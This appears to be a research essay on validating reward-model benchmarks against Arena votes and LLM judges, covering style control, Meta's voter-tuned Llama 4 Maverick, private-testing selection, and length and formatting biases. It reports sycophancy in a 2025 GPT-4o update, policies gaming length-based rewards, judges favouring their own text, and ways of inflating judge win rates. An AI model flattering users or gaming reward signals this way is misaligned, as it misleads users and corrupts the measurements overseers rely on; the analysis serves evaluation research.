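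Arena has since changed both the features in its style control and the default setting. In 2025 it tried adding emoji counts and tone, which lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7, and it said it would extend this control to all categories. But the style data LMArena released with 140,000 votes from April to July 2025 include only token and Markdown counts, so the standard control may still leave out emojis and tone. Style control seems to have been the usual setting by August 2025, since Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists a return to the plain formula for the search leaderboard as a special case.

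In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into comparisons. Those votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

An Arena score from early 2024 and one from late 2026 are different quantities, because the later score controls for style. When a benchmark is validated against plain scores, the correlation partly reflects any preference for length that the benchmark and the voters share. Using controlled scores removes most of that effect, but the correlation still reflects any shared preference for flattery, a confident tone or convincing mistakes, because the regression has no terms for them. Whether a ranking should leave out style at all is disputed, since some readers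 prefer a well-formatted answer.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Developers can also deliberately tune a model for voters. When Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. That score put the model in second place, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

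LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder (2025) reported that the published answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Surge AI gives the example of "what time is it?", which the model answered with bullet points, bold text and emojis without giving the time.

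LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd, as Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported. Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* has a harsh headline but acknowledges that Arena's rules did not forbid customized versions and that Meta had labelled the entry experimental.

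The two versions may differ in more than style, so style may not explain all 30 places. The experimental version kept its advantage as it received more votes. The sample output for Arena's ranking code on PyPI, the public index of Python software, still gives it 1067 points, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 1061. A developer could get the same result unintentionally by training a policy with a reward model that overrates long, cheerful answers. This would push the policy in the direction that Meta chose, and plain Arena scores would then count in the reward model's favour.

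### Private testing and the Leaderboard Illusion

Meta tested 27 unreleased versions on Arena under codenames before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues discovered this while auditing 243 models from 42 developers, with data on about 2 million battles. Google had ten private versions on the site between January and March 2025, and the researchers saw none from academic labs. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and the paper acknowledges that Cohere's experience there prompted the study.

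Private testing can inflate Arena scores because a developer can enter many versions of a model and publish only the best. Even if all the versions are equally good, the highest of several noisy scores will usually be too high. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model, Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

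Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlap. That is true, but a developer can exploit the same noise by picking the highest score among several versions. The main disagreement is about how much a developer can gain this way. In simulations, Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the variance behind these figures arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive.

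A rough calculation supports Arena here. The highest score among 50 equally good models is on average 2.25 standard errors above their mean, which is 14 points at 3,000 votes each and 25 points at 1,000. That much luck is enough to pass a few close rivals, but it is far less than 100 points.

The calculation applies only to versions of equal strength. If the versions differ, the developer ends up with the one voters like best, and collecting new votes will not remove its advantage. Arena regards this as a service that helps developers find their best model. That is fair if voters prefer the winner for its substance, but if they prefer it for its emojis, private testing selects for style, much as training on style would, but more slowly. Willison separately complained that Arena's first reply ignored the incentive to enter dozens of models and hide the low scores.

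In the second part of the paper, Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Most of this gap comes from different definitions of "open". The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight ones gives 38.6%.

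More Arena data could help a developer because prompts repeat. Among about 197,000 single-turn prompts that Cohere received through Arena, removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the total by 20% on average, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

To measure the benefit of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. Their win rates against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The 70% mixture therefore raised the win rate by 112% without improving the MMLU score. Arena pointed out that an LLM judge, not human voters, graded the Arena-Hard answers, so the experiment does not show the same gain on Arena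 itself. Singh and colleagues rely on the 98.6% correlation between the Arena-Hard and Arena rankings, but that correlation was measured on models as developers had built them, and it may not hold for models trained on Arena's own prompts.

Arena has tightened its procedures since then. It removes votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns, and limits how often the most repeated prompts count, which drops about 10% of votes. Since September 2025, if Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Its April 2026 policy still lets every developer test several private versions, within system limits.

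### The GPT-4o rollback

Flattery is harder to measure than length, and the best-documented case comes from ChatGPT, not Arena. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that the company finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

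Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Before release, the offline evaluations were mostly positive. So was the A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model and OpenAI measured their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations tracked sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. It released the model, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

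In the factor model, agreeableness loaded on both the reward and the A/B test, because user approval was part of both. A policy that had learned to please users would therefore do well in the test. The expert testers gave a much smaller and more subjective signal, but their errors were less likely to match the users' errors. The case is OpenAI's retrospective account, not an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not claim to have isolated the effect of the thumbs signal.

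In its first statement, reproduced on its developer forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Arena votes are also short-term feedback. About 70% of the votes in LMArena's 2025 release were the first of their session, which leaves voters little time to tire of praise.

### The case for votes

Despite all this, votes combine advantages that no other outcome measure does. The voter wrote the prompt and knows what the answer was for, while a grader reading it later can only guess. Model names are hidden, so a model's reputation cannot help it. No language model acts as judge, which matters because many reward models start from the same language models that researchers use as LLM judges and may well make the same mistakes. Voters are a different kind of grader, though their errors are not fully independent of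 a reward model's, since reward models can pick up human biases from their training data.

There is also evidence that voters respond to substance. Scale AI compared the same Claude models with and without extended thinking. The thinking versions won more often on difficult prompts, where extra reasoning should help, but showed little advantage on easy ones. That difference would be hard to explain if voters cared only about presentation.

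Voters' standards may change as chatbots improve. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, checked this with 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that met often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. It also rose among votes from the same person on the same pair, so new voters alone do not explain the increase.

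The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). People became harder to satisfy but still preferred the stronger model about as often. A validation study that ranks policies by pairwise votes can therefore use votes from different months more safely than one that counts how many answers people found acceptable.

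## Preference Proxy Evaluations tested against Arena votes

Frick and colleagues validated the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark on Arena. Arena votes supply the labels for one of the benchmark's two parts and were also used to measure the policies in the validation.

The human-preference set in Preference Proxy Evaluations contains 16,038 Arena votes on pairs of answers from 20 popular models. A reward model scores a point when it gives the voter's chosen answer the higher rating. The checkable set contains 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of general knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from one model. A program has marked each answer right or wrong, and the reward model has to pick the right answer from pairs that contain one of each.

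For the validation, Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, reasoning that these would be the hardest to tell apart. They used each one to label training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained a separate policy on each set of pairs with DPO. They put these nine policies and three unmodified Llama models on Arena, matched the twelve only against each other for six days in September 2024, and collected 12,190 votes.

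The choice of reward model affected the scores, which ranged from 1172 for the worst policy to 1216 for the best, a difference that corresponds to a 56% win rate. The starting model scored 1178 and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 1228, so training with the best reward model closed about three quarters of the gap between them. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and these scores.

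### One source for labels, prompts and votes

The benchmark and most of the training data came from the same sample of 50,000 Arena battles. After removing duplicates, personal information and harmful content, the researchers drew the 16,038 benchmark pairs and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts from it. The other 1,000 prompts came from MMLU-Pro and MATH, two of the tests behind the checkable set, and the researchers state that these prompts do not appear in PPE. They do not say this about the 7,000 Arena prompts. If they drew these at random without excluding the benchmark, about 2,250 would also be benchmark prompts, and more if the filtering had shrunk the sample much.

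If prompts were repeated between the benchmark and the training data, the benchmark would measure how well a reward model judges answers to the same questions it later labels. No answers would leak, because Llama wrote new ones for the training data. The outcome votes come from visitors to the same site, who ask similar questions, so a reward model's weakness on anything they rarely ask about would hardly show in the benchmark scores or the votes.

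It is unclear how many people contributed votes to both the benchmark and the outcome. Frick and colleagues report 6,120 voters for each. That number is consistent with the 1.99 votes per person reported for the outcome, so the benchmark figure may be a mistake. Even if nobody voted in both, the voters came from the same self-selected population.

The researchers relied on votes to avoid the biases of LLM judges and expert annotators, and they argue that a large pool of voters keeps any one person's taste from dominating. Averaging over thousands of people does remove individual quirks, but it preserves any preference that most of them share, such as a liking for longer answers.

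### A reward model that only prefers longer answers

Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which picks the longer answer. Its choices match 59.8% of the votes in the human-preference set, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models in the validation, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward at 59.3%. On English prompts it reaches 61.3% and beats six of the nine.

The table lists each reward model's accuracy on all votes, on votes where the shorter answer won, and on the checkable pairs. The last two columns list the Arena score of the policy trained with that reward model, without and with style control.

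| Reward model | All votes (%) | Shorter won (%) | Checkable (%) | Arena score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 55.8 | 69 | 1216 | 1209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 54.0 | 62 | 1209 | 1203 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 45.8 | 60 | 1204 | 1201 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 54.0 | 64 | 1200 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 56.8 | 61 | 1189 | 1185 |
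| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 54.7 | 61 | 1176 | 1171 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 54.5 | 56 | 1173 | 1170 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 52.4 | 63 | 1173 | 1170 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 62.7 | 61 | 1172 | 1170 |
| Length only | 59.8 | 6.1 | 46 | not trained | not trained |

The length-only baseline picks the winner in 6.1% of the votes where the shorter answer won. This figure is presumably above zero because the two ways of counting length differ slightly. The nine reward models pick the winner in 46% to 63% of these votes, so none of them depends on length alone.

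The baseline scores lowest on the checkable pairs, at 46%, ten points below the next lowest score. It gets only 31% on the coding problems, so the longer program was usually the wrong one. In best-of-n sampling from Llama-3-8B, the baseline's share of correct picks peaked at 45% and fell to 32% by n = 32. Athene-RM-70B's share peaked at 67% and was 65% at n = 32.

A reward model can score about 60% on the human-preference set just by counting words, and the best of the nine scores 66.6%, so the set's useful range is narrow. A developer who sees 61% cannot tell from that number alone whether the score reflects the content of the answers or only their length.

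PPE also includes metrics that clearly expose the length-only baseline. One compares each reward model's ranking of the 20 models whose answers are in the set with the ranking from the votes. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.34 for the baseline and between 0.69 and 0.95 for the nine reward models. Yet this metric had almost no relation to the Arena scores of the trained policies (a correlation of −0.05, calculated from the published tables), while plain accuracy had the strongest relation. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests that accuracy may suit tasks that rank individual answers, such as training, and that Spearman correlation may suit tasks that rank models. That is plausible, because DPO uses the reward model to compare single answers. But a pure length preference also scores fairly well on accuracy, the metric that agrees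 best with Arena votes.

Frick and colleagues did not train a policy with the length-only baseline. If such a policy had scored near 1200 on Arena, most of the improvement in the table could have come from longer answers.

### What style control changed

The researchers recalculated the Arena scores with Arena's style control, which accounts for length and Markdown. The gap between the best and worst policies fell from 44 points to 39, and the top five stayed in the same order.

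All nine trained policies lost between two and seven points, while the three unmodified Llama models moved by at most one point. Training seems to have pushed every policy slightly towards the style that voters like, whichever reward model supplied the labels. The best policy's lead over the starting model shrank from 38 points to 32, so measurable style accounted for about a sixth of its improvement.

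The correlations, recalculated from the published tables for the nine reward models, change little.

| Accuracy on | Correlation with Arena score | With style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-preference set | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Checkable set | 0.60 | 0.58 |

In the factor model, measured style accounts for about 0.05 of the 0.71 correlation with the plain Arena score. The correlation falls only to 0.70 after controlling for accuracy on the votes where the shorter answer won, a rough gauge of how much a reward model favours length. These figures are imprecise. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.71 runs from 0.08 to 0.93, and the intervals of neighbouring policies on Arena overlap.

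This experiment gives little support to the suspicion that PPE and Arena agree because both reward long, heavily formatted answers. The checkable set also suggests otherwise, since it predicts Arena scores nearly as well as the human-preference set does, even though voters played no part in labeling it.

The style effect might be larger with PPO, where a reward model's bias toward longer answers can build up from round to round, whereas these policies learned only from answers the starting model had already generated.

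The rerun also does not test other shared influences, including tone. Regressions on these votes cannot show what people elsewhere would have preferred, or how the policies would have done on questions that Arena visitors rarely ask. Learning that would require showing other people the same nine policies' responses to other prompts.

### How much weight the 0.77 can bear

Frick and colleagues do not say which measure produced the 0.77 correlation. Overall accuracy on the human-preference set gives a correlation of 0.71, and accuracy on single prompt categories gives correlations from 0.57 for maths to 0.79 for coding. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's weakest category predicts its policy's score better than its average does, with a correlation of up to 0.80, and suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where its reward model is weak. The idea makes sense, but the paper's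 heatmaps contain 74 correlations, all calculated from the same nine policies, and the highest of so many will usually overstate how well the benchmark predicts policy scores.

The result also depends heavily on two reward models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B. Without them, the correlation drops from 0.71 to 0.28 for the human-preference set and from 0.60 to 0.29 for the checkable set. Leaving out the two best performers is a harsh test, because it removes much of the variation that a benchmark is supposed to detect. Still, the drop means that PPE identified the two strongest reward models but gave little information about the order of the other seven. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, for example, agreed with fewer votes than the length-only baseline but produced the fourth-best policy.

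Frick and three of the study's other researchers had also worked on Athene. Voters did not know which policy they were judging, so this overlap could not have directly influenced their votes, but it makes a replication by another group using other strong reward models more valuable.

The comparison with RewardBench is less favourable to PPE than it looks. Frick and colleagues found that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores of their policies, but they had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores. Selecting on a score narrows its range and weakens its correlation with other measures. PPE did not face this problem because the models were not selected on their PPE scores.

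### Later evidence

In the closest thing to a replication, Malik and colleagues also scored the 17 reward models from their PPO experiment on PPE. They measured outcomes by the average score on a set of mostly checkable tasks, rather than by Arena votes. Across all 17 models, accuracy on PPE's human-preference set correlates 0.99 with results from best-of-16 sampling and 0.89 with results from PPO, calculated from their published table. However, three of the 17 were poor reward models, some of them trained on deliberately reversed preferences, and almost any benchmark would rank these three at the bottom. Without them, the correlations are 0.88 for best-of-16 sampling and −0.29 for PPO.

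The 0.88 agreement is good evidence for PPE. Programs can check the answers in every best-of-16 task except AlpacaEval, so the agreement cannot come from an outcome measure that favors the same responses as Arena voters for reasons of taste. PPE's votes evidently reflect correctness as well as what Arena visitors like.

The negative correlation for PPO comes from three reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct, whereas the policy Malik and colleagues trained came from the Tulu family. Those three scored at least 63.2% on PPE, near the top, but the policies trained with them averaged only 54.5 to 56.4 on the tasks. The nine good reward models built on Tulu and trained on similar prompts produced policies that averaged 59.5 to 60.7. Among those nine, the correlation between PPE and the PPO result is only 0.12, because the policies are all about equally good, leaving almost no differences to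 predict. Malik and colleagues saw the same pattern on the other benchmarks they tested, including their own.

Lai and colleagues trained policies with generative reward models and report a correlation of 0.22 between the reward models' accuracy on PPE's human-preference set and the policies' performance. The correlations for two other benchmarks were only slightly higher, at 0.37 and 0.38. They propose a score that also takes into account the reasoning behind each verdict, and this score has a correlation of 0.96 with policy performance. That figure probably overstates how well the score would work elsewhere, because they had trained some of the reward models to reason better.

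Developers have nonetheless treated the original result as settled. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) cites the strong correlation with trained policies and calls PPE a "reliable benchmark" for real-world use, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes it among five standard tests. *CSPF* (2026) combines several reward models, tunes and validates the combination on Arena votes, then uses PPE's human-preference set as an "out-of-distribution" test. It keeps the PPE pairs out of training, but their votes come from the same site, so a method that had learned the particular tastes of Arena visitors would still pass.

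*BiasReducer* (2026) builds on the idea of testing reward models on votes that shorter answers won. From LMArena's release of 140,000 votes, it selects English prompts without code where the preferred answer was neither the longer nor the more heavily formatted one. A reward model that scores only length should fail this test badly. But the test still relies on Arena voters to decide which answer is better, so it cannot detect a reward model that favors a confident or flattering tone as they do.

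## Win rates given by LLM judges

Frick and colleagues needed six days and 12,190 votes to rank twelve models on Arena. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an LLM judge can evaluate a model for $10 to $20. The best-known benchmarks that use LLM judges are AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard.

### How each benchmark produces a number

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, meant to represent what people asked Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, supplies a fixed baseline answer to each prompt. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, sees the baseline answer and the evaluated model's answer in random order and outputs the probability that the evaluated model's is better. The win rate is the average of these 805 probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

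MT-Bench, from 2023, has 80 questions in eight categories, and each question has a follow-up. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 answers from 1 to 10, without comparing them to a baseline, and the score is the average grade. For maths and other questions with a definite solution, the judge's prompt also includes a reference answer.

Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard from 200,000 Arena prompts. They removed duplicates, longer conversations and prompts in other languages, then had GPT-4 Turbo check each remaining prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. They kept prompts with at least six of the seven and drew two from each of 250 topics. The baseline is GPT-4-0314, the first release of GPT-4. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own answer first and then marks its preference on a five-point scale. It judges each prompt twice, with the answers swapped the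 second time, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the verdicts into a win rate against the baseline, in which heavy losses count more than narrow ones.

### What is still in use

MT-Bench was the first to saturate. Li and colleagues compared the scores of 20 leading models from April 2024. The confidence intervals did not overlap for 22.6% of model pairs on MT-Bench, 83.2% on AlpacaEval and 87.4% on Arena-Hard.

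In 2026, researchers use the older benchmarks mainly to study judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested judges on 400 pairs of MT-Bench answers that people had already compared. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) took 100 prompts from AlpacaEval. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists 72 models for the first version of Arena-Hard, and the ten best all date from 2024. A second version has 750 prompts and a newer baseline, o3-mini, according to NVIDIA's evaluation toolkit code on GitHub.

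Win rates against an old baseline differ little between strong models. An improvement of 100 points on Arena's scale raises a model's win rate from 50% to 64% against an equal opponent, but only from 90% to 94% against a baseline that it already beats 90% of the time.

This matters less for validating reward models, because the policies are usually small. The bigger problem there is that Arena-Hard win rates are too imprecise to separate similar policies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting policy that Frick and colleagues used, wins 21.3% of the time on Arena-Hard, with a margin of error of about two points either way. Their best and worst policies were 44 Arena points apart, which would be about 4.5 points of win rate at that level if the judge's verdicts gave the same gap as the votes. Arena-Hard could barely distinguish those two policies, and it could not order the seven in between.

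### What sways a judge

The 2023 MT-Bench study found that LLM judges favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. It also reported that GPT-4 agreed with people 80% to 85% of the time. Developers have since replaced the models it tested, and some of the biases have changed.

Soumik ran five newer judges between April and June 2025. Most of the test pairs had the same content on both sides, so a fair judge should have called those ties. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer or more formatted answer, minus the share on which it chose the other. With no ties, a score of +0.44 means a 72–28 split.

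| Judge | Bias towards longer | Bias towards Markdown | Agreement with people, simple prompt | Agreement, combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

The length test used 50 pairs, in which the longer answer was mostly a padded version of the shorter one. With so few pairs, the margin of error is roughly ±0.25, so the negative scores for Claude and GPT-4o may be noise. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was the longer one cut to about 40% of its length, and the judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. The judges detect missing content, although several also reward padding.

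The last column comes from a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, with each pair judged in both orders. This setup brought most judges closer to the human labels, but it also raised the length bias of Claude to +0.14, GPT-4o to +0.28 and Llama to +0.56. People tend to favour longer answers too, so agreeing with them more often does not make a judge less biased.

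Formatting had the largest effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown, most for maths and factual questions and least for creative writing. Soumik showed each pair in both orders, so position cannot explain this preference. Two people compared 30 of the pairs to check whether Markdown is easier to read. They preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges. But the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, and one of them was Soumik, so the 57% is a rough estimate.

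Position bias was at most 0.04, though Soumik measured it on pairs of identical answers, which are easy to call a tie. On the MT-Bench pairs, GPT-4o called a tie 4% of the time when it judged each pair once. When it judged both orders and contradictory verdicts counted as ties, the tie rate was 21%, so it seems to have changed its verdict with the order on about one pair in six. Randomising the order, as AlpacaEval does, or judging both orders, as Arena-Hard does, turns most of this effect into random noise.

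According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), judges also prefer answers with citations, numbers and technical terms, whether or not they are correct. Soumik also used LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. With the simple prompt, the five judges picked the better answer only 66.5% to 83.5% of the time.

### Favouring its own text

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. To separate bias from quality, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 2,000 answers from 20 other models. They treated two answers as equally good if their average grades differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

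Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs. When it compared two answers from other models, it chose an arbitrarily designated one both times in 43% of pairs. The difference, +0.31, was the highest self-preference score of the 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.23, because it chose its own answer in only 19% of pairs. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three had no significant preference.

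Yang and colleagues argue that the subtraction removes general preferences for length and style, but it probably doesn't remove them fully. The designated answer in the baseline is arbitrary, so a preference for bullet points averages out there and isn't subtracted. A judge that prefers bullet points and also writes them will therefore still appear to favour its own answers. This fits the finding of *Beyond the Surface* (2025) that response style and training data both affect self-preference. For a benchmark, it hardly matters whether the judge favours its own answers as such or only their style, because a policy that writes like the judge gains either way.

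LLM judges' bias toward their own or related models has had a modest effect on rankings so far. With GPT-4 Turbo as the Arena-Hard judge, OpenAI's models ranked on average 0.6 places higher than in the human ranking, and Anthropic's Claude models 0.8 places lower. Averaging in verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced both shifts. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tried three judges on five models. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% and GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%, but all three judges put the five models in the same order. However, those models were far apart in strength, and a 13-point difference would be enough to reorder policies trained from the same starting model.

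### The length correction in AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this formula to verdicts that the judge had already given:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m\tanh\left(\frac{L_m-L_b}{\text{std}(L_m-L_b)}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

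The model term is the judge's general preference for the evaluated model $m$ over the baseline $b$.

In the length term, $L$ is the length of an answer. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the length gap on a common scale, and the tanh function limits it to between −1 and 1, because an extra paragraph matters less when an answer is already much longer. The weight $\phi_m$, estimated separately for each model, measures how strongly length affects the verdict.

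In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$ for the baseline, and $\psi$ is how much that difficulty affects each model. This term accounts for some of the variation between prompts, which makes the other estimates more precise, but it does not correct a bias.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, keep the other two terms and average the resulting probabilities over the 805 prompts.

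In an invented example, suppose a policy has a model term of 0.2 and its answers are 0.95 standard deviations longer than the baseline's. With a length weight of 0.5, the length term is 0.5 × tanh(0.95) = 0.37. On a prompt where the instruction term is zero, the judge prefers the policy with probability σ(0.57), or 64%. Correcting for length by removing this term lowers the probability to σ(0.2), or 55%. Suppose a second policy has a model term of 0.3 and answers slightly shorter than the baseline's, with a length term of −0.1. Its win rate is 55% before the correction and 57% after it, so the correction reverses the order of the two policies and, in a validation study, would also reverse the order of the reward models that produced them.

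Length control makes the benchmark harder to game. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. With it, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Several models trained or filtered with PairRM, a reward model that compares answers in pairs, scored lower with length control. One of them, which also used PairRM for best-of-16 sampling, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places in the ranking.

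Across 38 models, length control raised the Spearman correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and it is a little surprising, since Arena's scores at the time did not control for style and its voters like long answers. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 Turbo's judgments favored long answers even more than the voters' did. On the 20 leading models that Li and colleagues studied, the length-controlled version correlated 0.92 with Arena's English ranking, but only 0.88 with a style-controlled ranking on hard prompts.

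### Why the correction is incomplete

AlpacaEval's standard correction adjusts only for length, not for formatting, which was the largest bias in Soumik's tests. Dubois and colleagues point out that the same regression could include other features. Li and colleagues also object to its use of the absolute gap in length, and for Arena-Hard they used the proportional measure from Arena's style control.

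Length-controlled win rates can still be manipulated. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% uncorrected to 25.9% length-controlled. Limiting the size of the length weight reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. In separate work, researchers have obtained high win rates from LLM judges with constant answers that ignore the prompt.

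Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, that longer answers often contain more information, which people want. They gave GPT-4 three different instructions and had both human raters and the GPT-4 Turbo judge compare its answers with the AlpacaEval baseline.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human win rate | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled |
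|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

In all three cases the uncorrected win rate is closer to the human one. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable. They propose comparing each answer with a baseline answer of similar length, which brought the judge within about one point of the human raters.

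The table shows that length control can remove credit for useful detail. It doesn't show that the uncorrected win rate is better, because the human raters may also have overvalued length. Length control was never meant to predict their votes on answers of different lengths. A developer who cares about what users will choose has reason to prefer the uncorrected win rate, while one who suspects padding has reason to prefer the corrected one. Hu and colleagues' evidence also comes from a single model, GPT-4, answering under different instructions. A regression that estimates one length weight per model may do better for comparing models that differ in more than their instructions.

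### A reward that only measures length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much a policy can gain from optimizing length alone. They ran PPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama models, first with a trained reward model and then with a reward that depended only on an answer's length and peaked at a target of between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the task. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared each policy with its starting model on 500 prompts per task.

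| Task | PPO with reward model | PPO with length reward | Longest of 8 samples | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 58% | 56% | 48% | 2% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% | 53% |
| Dialogue | 63% | 64% | 52% | 27% |

The first three columns are win rates against the starting model. The margin of error on 500 prompts is about four points, so the length reward did as well as the trained reward models on all three tasks. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. On web questions, almost none of the increase remained within these bands, so nearly all of it came from longer answers.

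Other results suggest that the judge was not just counting words. On web questions, the policy trained on length wrote shorter answers (118 tokens on average) than normal PPO (230) or the longest-of-eight method (141), yet it had a higher win rate than longest-of-eight (56% against 48%). Its win rate fell to 53% when Singhal and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They suspect that the penalty stopped the policy from padding with repetition and pushed it towards more descriptive answers. Training on length may therefore have made some answers better.

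Either way, this weakens the case for using such win rates to validate reward benchmarks. A reward with no information about correctness produced policies as successful as those from trained reward models, so the win rate did not distinguish the two kinds of reward. A policy trained on Frick and colleagues' length-only baseline might therefore have done well with an LLM judge.

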